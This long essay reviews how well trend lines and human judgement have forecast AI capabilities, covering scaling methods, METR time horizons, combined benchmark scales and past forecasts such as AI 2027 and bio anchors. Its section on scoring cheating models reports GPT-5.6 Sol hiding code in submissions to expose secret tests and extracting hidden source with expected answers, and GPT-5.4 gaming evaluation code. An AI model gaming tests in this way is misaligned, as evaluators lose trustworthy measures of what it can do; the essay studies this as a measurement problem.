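If training compute grows four- to sixfold a year, predicting an ability 4.3-fold ahead in compute gives ten to thirteen months' warning, and predicting it 1.9-fold ahead gives four to six. By comparison, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores covered a thousandfold increase in compute, but smaller models could already solve some of the programming problems.

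The method's margin of error is also large compared with how far ahead it predicts. When Snell and colleagues applied it to APPS, a set of hard programming problems that Llama 2 models almost always failed, they predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in the loss corresponds to nearly a threefold error in model size, although many of the errors on the four benchmarks were much smaller than 0.1. Nobody can check the APPS prediction, because Meta didn't release a larger Llama 2.

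Fine-tuning also requires someone to name the ability and collect examples of it, so the method would not have revealed abilities missing from Andrew Ng's 2016 table. Snell and colleagues add that the method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills, because fine-tuning on little data often fails to improve a model's general abilities.

### What happens when training methods change

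Neither method was tested on reasoning models. Ruan and colleagues finished collecting data just before the first one came out, and Snell and colleagues used older open models. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores without changing its pre-training compute, so a relation between the two could quickly become outdated.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this with about 7,000 sets of model results from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve to show how high a score developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They placed the curve so that only 2% of models scored above it. They then checked whether newer models still fell below it.

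On four of the benchmarks, the curve held from each period to the next, with the share of newer models below it within two percentage points of the target. On hard mathematics problems, the curve kept rising. The estimated best score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. A forecaster relying on the early relation between size and maths scores would have expected a score that high only from far larger models, if at all.

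Even the stable benchmarks changed over a longer period. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the corresponding estimate for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this increase may come from training models of the same size on more data, which takes more compute. But it suggests that a curve that works for the next few months can be badly wrong after a few years. Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models only within the older models' compute range, so their results provide little evidence about models trained with much more compute.

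### Two benchmarks that started near zero

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports a best score of 0.5% for frontier models at the benchmark's release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

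The 0.5% score alone was compatible with almost any forecast, because a single score near zero doesn't show how fast the odds of success are growing. Suppose the score follows an S-curve over time, so that these odds double at regular intervals. Over six months, a score of 0.5% becomes 1% if the odds double every six months, 4% if they double every two months, and 24% if they double every month. The actual doubling time was about three weeks.

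One more score made a large difference to the prediction. An S-curve through the March and July results predicts between 55% and 70% for 3 September, depending on whether one dates the first score by the model's release or the benchmark's. The actual score was 62.7%, in the middle of this range. This accuracy is partly luck, because the curve has only two points and the last two scores came from different companies' models. Still, it fits Snell and colleagues' claim that prediction is far easier once models have begun to improve.

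By July, the forecaster would have had about six weeks' warning. They would also have had to specify the set-up, because on the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness (the software that connects a model to the test) that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports a best score of about 5% when the benchmark came out in July 2025, and a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra fourteen months later. A score of 5% means two or three correct answers, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 15%.

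The two scores are also not on quite the same scale. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems after a review addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faults in the earlier test may have caused some of the early failures and made the starting score too low, but they can't explain most of a rise to nearly 100%.

General capability indices did much better at predicting the overall level of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated from data up to December 2025 that the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by about 15 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

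Yet this accurate forecast would not have helped anyone predict scores on ARC-AGI-3. At 15 points a year, the index rises about 7.5 points in six months. On FrontierMath, the odds of success rose by about 46% for each index point. If the odds on ARC-AGI-3 had risen at the same rate, the best score in September would have been about 8%. Instead, they more than doubled with each point. A forecaster in March could not have known this, even from good results on a related benchmark. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, but the model's preview version scored only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3.

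The index gave forecasters a reason to doubt that the near-zero scores reflected a lasting limit. Models were improving quickly overall, and people could solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment, so a low score in March was poor evidence for a low score a year later. This would have justified forecasting a wide range of scores, with a substantial chance of very high ones, but not a specific date for reaching them.

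More detailed testing might have narrowed the range. Snell and colleagues' method would have been hard to use on FrontierMath Tier 4, because 50 problems are too few for fine-tuning. But researchers could have collected more data, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for arithmetic. The lowest possible score above zero is 2% with one attempt at each of the 50 problems, but 0.02% with a hundred attempts at each. That is low enough to show whether successive models are getting closer to solving problems they still nearly always fail.

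## Whether the measured quantities keep their meaning

A forecaster can extend a trend line only if all its points measure the same thing. METR's time horizon, the measure behind many of the extrapolations so far, became hard to keep consistent in 2026 because its tasks were nearly too easy for the best models.

### When the longest tasks run out

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. If the model completes almost all the tasks, its fitted S-curve could cross 50% at almost any greater length. In May 2026, METR could say only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, because just 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person that long. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

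Five tasks provide little information about an agent's time horizon. Suppose one agent would succeed on half of all 16-hour tasks and another on 80%. The weaker agent has a 19% chance of completing at least four of the five, and the stronger has a 26% chance of completing three or fewer. Yet the stronger agent's 50% horizon would be four to six times as long, assuming the usual ratio between METR's 50% and 80% horizons.

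The trouble had begun by February, with Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for the model's 12-hour horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." Even 5 hours is above the ceiling of the Wharton team's S-curve, so the measurement still counts against that curve. But it cannot show whether progress had sped up, because the interval covers 3.7 doublings, or sixteen months of progress at METR's doubling time since 2023.

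In November, METR released a new task suite in a post by Kinniment and colleagues, whose title describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities kept improving exponentially. The method needs tasks that models fail. Longer tasks restore those failures, but they are also harder to time. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler calculates that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

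### Scoring models that cheat

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to expose the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored such attempts.

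| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The usual rule counts cheating attempts as failures, though the model might have completed the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust, and the highest is at least 24 times the lowest.

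The scoring rule mattered less for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives horizons of 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed, though the article is AI-generated and so a weak source.

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Forecasters can't use this judgement to test the trend, because METR relied on the trend to reach it, though that may be a sensible way to assess a model's risks. Forecasters also have to keep the harness (the software around the model) constant, because GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended so much on it.

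### Half the time or nearly always

Even when the measurement is reliable, a model's time horizon depends on the success rate chosen. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on LessWrong, lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The figures for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes.

METR's S-curve also implies horizons at higher success rates. If h is the 50% horizon and β the slope, the horizon at success rate p is

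t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

GPT-5's two figures give a slope of about 0.81. The last three rows of the table extend the same curve.

| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

Nobody has checked those last rows. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

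For unsupervised use, the 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% horizon, but it is often still too lenient. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks in a row, any failure ruins it, and failures are independent. An agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks completes the whole job about 0.1% of the time, compared with 11% for an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and 90% for one that succeeds on 99%.

The 50% horizon is more useful when someone can easily check the result and run the agent again. But repeated attempts help only to a limited extent. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. More attempts could help only with the remaining third, so they could raise the share it completed from roughly half to two thirds at most.

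METR finds very similar trends in time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, and expects the same at higher rates. If so, requiring more reliability mainly makes the predicted date later. GPT-5's 80% horizon is about 2.5 doublings below its 50% horizon, a delay of ten months if horizons double every four months. Extending the curve to 99% puts that horizon about eight doublings below the 50% horizon, a delay of more than two and a half years.

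### From test scores to finished work

An AI system with a long and reliable horizon might still be unable to do a job. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can mark the answers. METR compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project could do in a day, which is less than an experienced employee could do. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

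In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. For example, the tasks involve no other agents, and they rarely require care with a limited resource or penalize a single mistake. He concludes that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

That conclusion is too strong if the gap between tests and real work stays the same size. If the horizon for real work is always a tenth of the benchmark horizon, for example, it doubles just as fast and reaches each level 3.3 doublings later, or thirteen months later if the doubling time is four months. But if the gap is growing, the horizon for real work doubles more slowly than the benchmark horizon, and a forecast based on the benchmark gets worse the further ahead it goes.

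Naam argues that the gap is growing, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because their designers need to mark the results automatically. But his comparison of growth rates at OpenAI covers only June to October 2026. Employees also choose which tasks to give AI, so the tasks' length may partly reflect employees' habits.

Human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*. The changes worked but were poorly written or broke the project's conventions. If maintainers kept rejecting half, the number of acceptable changes would still rise in proportion to the score.

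Finished products may increase more slowly than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

A simple model shows how such a gap could arise. Suppose that coding takes up a share s of the time needed for a release, and that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast but changes nothing else. Releases become 1.3 times as frequent if

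1 − s + s/2.8 = 1/1.3

which gives s ≈ 36%. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%. Coding activity could then follow its trend for years while releases levelled off, unless AI also sped up the rest of the work. The true explanation may be different, since extra code may also be less valuable or take time to reach users.

Workers' own estimates are a poor substitute for measured output. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Benchmark scores for the company's models were rising only about twice as fast as before. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

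### An audit of the public record

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones by relating capability to training compute. He assembled a database of 62 AI systems with their benchmark results, corrections and changes of method up to 12 August 2026. He concluded that the database could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions, so he wrote an audit of the evidence instead.

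Costa needed a compute estimate and a METR time horizon for each system. He found compute estimates for 43 systems and horizons for 26, but only seven had both, which was too few. Compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every closed model from 2026 in his sample. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had compute estimates, but none had a horizon on METR's current suite. The missing compute estimates are therefore concentrated among the newest and most capable models. This matters for forecasts like that of Whitfill and colleagues, who predict slower growth in time horizons from slower growth in compute.

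Costa also found that new versions of a test can change the scale. He compared seven models' horizons on METR's old and new suites and found that each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39. This change in scale alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, which accounts for most of the drop to 131 days that METR reported. The comparison can't show which suite was more accurate.

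The choice of scoring formula can matter just as much. Costa compared six models on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. When he expressed the scores as the log-odds of a correct answer, MMLU-Pro looked like MMLU with a fixed amount of difficulty added. In plain percentages, each point gained on MMLU corresponded to 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. He estimates that detecting a 10% change of scale in such comparisons would take 23 to 31 models tested on both versions.

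METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%), so an error in its tasks or methods could affect most of the record. That share overstates how much the field as a whole depends on METR, because Costa seems to have counted each model's 50% and 80% horizons separately (the 52 results cover 26 models), and he included few results from other benchmarks. He says his percentages describe only his sample, which he chose partly to suit the planned forecast. Developers may have much better data than the public.

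Costa argues that a forecast based on release dates can be useful without compute data, and that a benchmark can be informative even if it changes. But he says forecasters should specify what they are predicting, which version of a test they use and how they link it to earlier versions. They should also report the model's tools and compute budget, missing data and any dependence between sources, and specify in advance a test on past data. These requirements are sensible, but Costa did not test whether forecasts that meet them are more accurate.

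### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

One remedy is to combine many benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues did with the S-curve method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two.

Suppose the slope of every S-curve is 1. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts it 2 units higher. It scores 12% on a hard benchmark, whose difficulty is therefore 2 units above the newer model's capability. If the newest model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it is 4 units above the old model, even though the two have no benchmark in common.

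Ho and colleagues made such comparisons all at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and they set the scale by fixing the difficulty and slope of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The calculation used neither release dates nor compute, yet the best models' capabilities rose along a nearly straight line over time.

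GPT-5 scored 2.65 on this scale. Extending the trend of 0.55 units a year by three years from October 2025, Ho and colleagues projected a frontier score of about 4.4 for October 2028. They equated the gain with three times the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They also converted the projection into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, using the formula

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

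For a capability C of 4.4, this gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 hours. The 17 weeks therefore seem to be 168-hour weeks, which would make them well over a year of full-time work.

The formula was fairly accurate for the models that Ho and colleagues had held out, but those models had horizons of at most a few hours. The projection uses the formula to predict a horizon more than 800 times as long as GPT-5's. Small changes in the trend also produce large changes in the projected horizon. Ho and colleagues found that progress had accelerated from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. If the faster rate continued for three years, the projected horizon would be nearly five times as long as at 0.55 units a year.

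The paper calls its projection naive because it ignores what drives the trend. In a test on past data, a straight-line projection from September 2024 slightly underestimated the next year's progress because reasoning models arrived soon afterwards. The paper's method for detecting such accelerations gave false alarms in 38% of simulations that had no acceleration.

### How far a joint scale answers the audit

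A joint scale deals best with benchmarks that models have outgrown. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. A harder benchmark can then extend the scale, but only once some models have middling scores on it. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model still scored poorly on them.

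The links between tests are also stronger than Costa's because they are based on many more models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. It still assumes an S-curve, so Costa's concern about the choice of formula remains. Many of the scores come from outside sources that tested models with different prompts, tools or amounts of compute. Combining the tests also doesn't correct for any cheating by models on them.

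Missing compute data don't affect the trend over time, but they limit any attempt to explain it. Ho and colleagues could measure the effect of compute in only three families of Llama models. Their estimates of how much algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability each year ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold.

The scale depends less on any one test designer and more on the people who choose which benchmarks to combine. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions. Epoch AI collects the data. Google DeepMind, whose models are on the scale, paid for the study and employs two of its five authors.

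A single overall score also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall capability predicted, but several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. A forecast of one skill may be more accurate if it extrapolates only the results for that skill.

The joint scale is weakest at connecting scores with effects outside the tests. Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks cover only some economically useful tasks and probably favour mathematics and reasoning. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index when it found that the company's progress had nearly doubled. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that this index measures easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. To correct for that, researchers would need to know how scores relate to results at work,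 but Costa's record contains only four field experiments and 62 benchmark results.

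## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasters have predicted many of these quantities anyway, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare predictions with results. Some forecasters used a formula to extend past values. Others used judgement, though many of them looked at past values too. The most useful cases are those in which someone recorded the forecast in advance and both methods answered the same question.

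### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025.

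Four of the 38 concerned what AI systems would achieve on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU, QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the results that occurred, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

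| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Their errors on the four results should count as fewer than four independent mistakes, because a single unexpectedly fast rise in general ability would have raised all four.

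The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. Experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

The institute compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants beat neither rule. The median of their forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

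This is good evidence for extrapolation over two or three years, but the result combines all 38 questions. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions, so the result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores.

Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk, so a good record over three years is little help in deciding whose forecast for 2100 to believe.

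In an earlier experiment, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in this experiment too, on tests such as MATH, and that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind made the largest errors. Steinhardt's own forecasts and the combined forecast of users of the website Metaculus were the most accurate.

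### A survey and a fitted curve on the same benchmarks

Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate, at least among people who followed AI. AI Digest (2025) asked 421 of them, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

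In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues, some of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, forecast three of the same benchmarks by formula. They started from Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of models that were at the frontier when they came out:

Elo = c × release date + d

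They then used an S-curve to convert a rating into a benchmark score:

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

The constants c, d, e and f come from past data. The forecast for January 2026 takes the expected rating from the line and puts it into the second formula. In tests on earlier frontier models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. A version based on the common factor behind several benchmarks had a typical error of 8.2 points, but many frontier models lacked the scores it needed.

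Scores here also depended on the harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness Pimpale and colleagues used and 62% with the best public one, so they made separate forecasts for simple and highly optimised harnesses. The table uses the optimised forecasts where they exist, because the survey question was about the best score anyone would achieve.

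| Benchmark | Best score given to survey respondents | Survey median | Fitted curve | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is an expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | none | 72.6% |
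| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | none | 40.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the curve and the survey had nearly the same errors. On RE-Bench, the survey was almost exact and the curve was far too low. But that curve used only METR's results, and METR had made little effort to get the best performance out of the models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this, and the arrival of reasoning models, might make their forecasts too cautious. They expected an AI system to reach the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A system reached it at least a year before their central date, though on only five of the seven problems.

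Some respondents extended past rates of improvement themselves, so the survey did not test judgement alone. On RE-Bench, those with middling forecasts tended to extrapolate from previous improvement, but their figures varied with their method. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the trend and argued that the tasks were hard, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The survey also gave Cybench respondents an outdated starting point, because the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

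The near-perfect median forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that it said scored about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was roughly 30 points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that about two thirds of the people on the leaderboard answered after the announcement. A different mix of early and late answers would have made the overall median less accurate.

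Respondents were fairly good at judging their uncertainty about benchmarks. The ranges they were 80% sure of contained the right answer between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same forecasters did worse on effects outside the tests. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their ranges for revenue included the actual figure. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

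Part of the revenue error came from bad data. The survey gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling Epoch AI's figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she says she predicted $17 billion and also overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her errors in 2025 were the opposite of those forecasters are often criticized for, which are underestimating test scores and overestimating practical value.

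The survey's forecasts about dangerous capabilities were mixed. OpenAI then rated its models' risks as low, medium, high or critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise to medium and a 65% chance that the rating for autonomous action would too, and both did. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance of a high rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts the high rating as having happened, and thinks respondents underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise. But OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest had at first planned to leave the question unresolved.

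### AI 2027 after its first year

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people. The group based its numbers on a mixture of trend lines and judgement. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it measured the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 50% would mean that the same progress took twice as long.

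Their overall figure was about 65%. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than they predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast. In a later comment on Second Thoughts, someone who seems to be one of the graders wrote that revenue had since moved further ahead of the forecast and that the valuation had caught up.

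The measured accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on the version used. The horizon at 80% success grew at 104% of the pace in a central projection from the group's model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. To keep these from dominating, the forecasters gave each category equal weight, which produced grades of 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters chose the method and graded their own work, though they published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results.

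### Trend lines extended into 2026

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser predicted that AI models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. His argument for following exponential trends relied partly on METR's chart. By METR's usual measure, Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026, with a 12-hour horizon. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also reports that models can complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day.

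The 12-hour horizon is for 50% success. Based on METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would be only two to three hours, so someone who takes "work autonomously" to require reliability could say the forecast failed. Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. That prediction will be harder to grade because he didn't say how many industries or which tests would count.

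In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The record then was 4 hours 49 minutes, so she was assuming a doubling time of about five months. By early March she thought this forecast was clearly too low. She also predicted that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169, close to the existing trend of 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September, so that forecast looks about right or slightly low.

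One 2026 question allows a direct comparison between a trend line and three groups of people. ForecastBench uses the Brier score to measure how well AI models predict real events. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would close the gap in about 15 months. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

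The institute had also asked a panel when AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark score. The median answers were 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from AI scientists and other experts, and 2033 from the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched the superforecasters' score. If so, the trend line was closer than any of the three groups, although matching the score is slightly easier than beating it.

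Whether AI has matched superforecasters is still in dispute. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses statistics to estimate how they would have done since then, and says this estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, the company that employs the Superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI has not equalled them in the company's own work for clients, though it calls this a small sample. It also notes that professional forecasters at Metaculus still beat AI by a large margin in quarterly contests. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

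### How one growth rate moved a date by decades

None of those forecasts covered more than a few years. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report used trends to estimate when AI would match human intelligence, and its central estimate was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how a largely sound model could have produced a date that now looks about twenty years too late.

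Cotra first estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system. She made several guesses from biology, including one based on the computation in a human brain and one on all the computation in animal brains during evolution, and took a weighted average. She then projected effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The predicted date is when effective compute reaches the required amount. If its growth rate stays constant, the wait is

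years = log₁₀(compute needed / compute available) / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's model, and in a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's newer data. Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending and the falling price of computation well. But they had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated 200%, a threefold improvement. This and smaller errors led them to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year when it was growing 10.7-fold.

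Alexander describes the gap to human-level AI in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the algorithmic rate shortens the 22 years to 13. The actual models let growth rates change over time, so their dates differ from these estimates. Davidson's version gave 2043, and it gave 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers.

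Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, sometimes by a factor of ten. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this rate than on any of her other main estimates.

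The extrapolation went wrong because the trend came from a different task. Its range of uncertainty was also too narrow. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges for important growth rates.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects instead that social pressure favoured a respectable date and that Cotra would have adjusted other numbers to keep it. Alexander replied that she had used the only suitable study of algorithmic progress available at the time. The commenter pointed out that Cotra later moved her estimate to 2040 without simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress, so she could have chosen an earlier date within the model.

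Human-level AI has not arrived by the usual definitions, so nobody can yet judge the forecasts of 2053 and 2030. Only the forecast growth rates can be checked so far. Errors in these rates compound, so an extrapolated trend can be useful over one year but misleading over twenty. Cotra's rate would underestimate effective compute by a factor of three after one year and about 230 after five.

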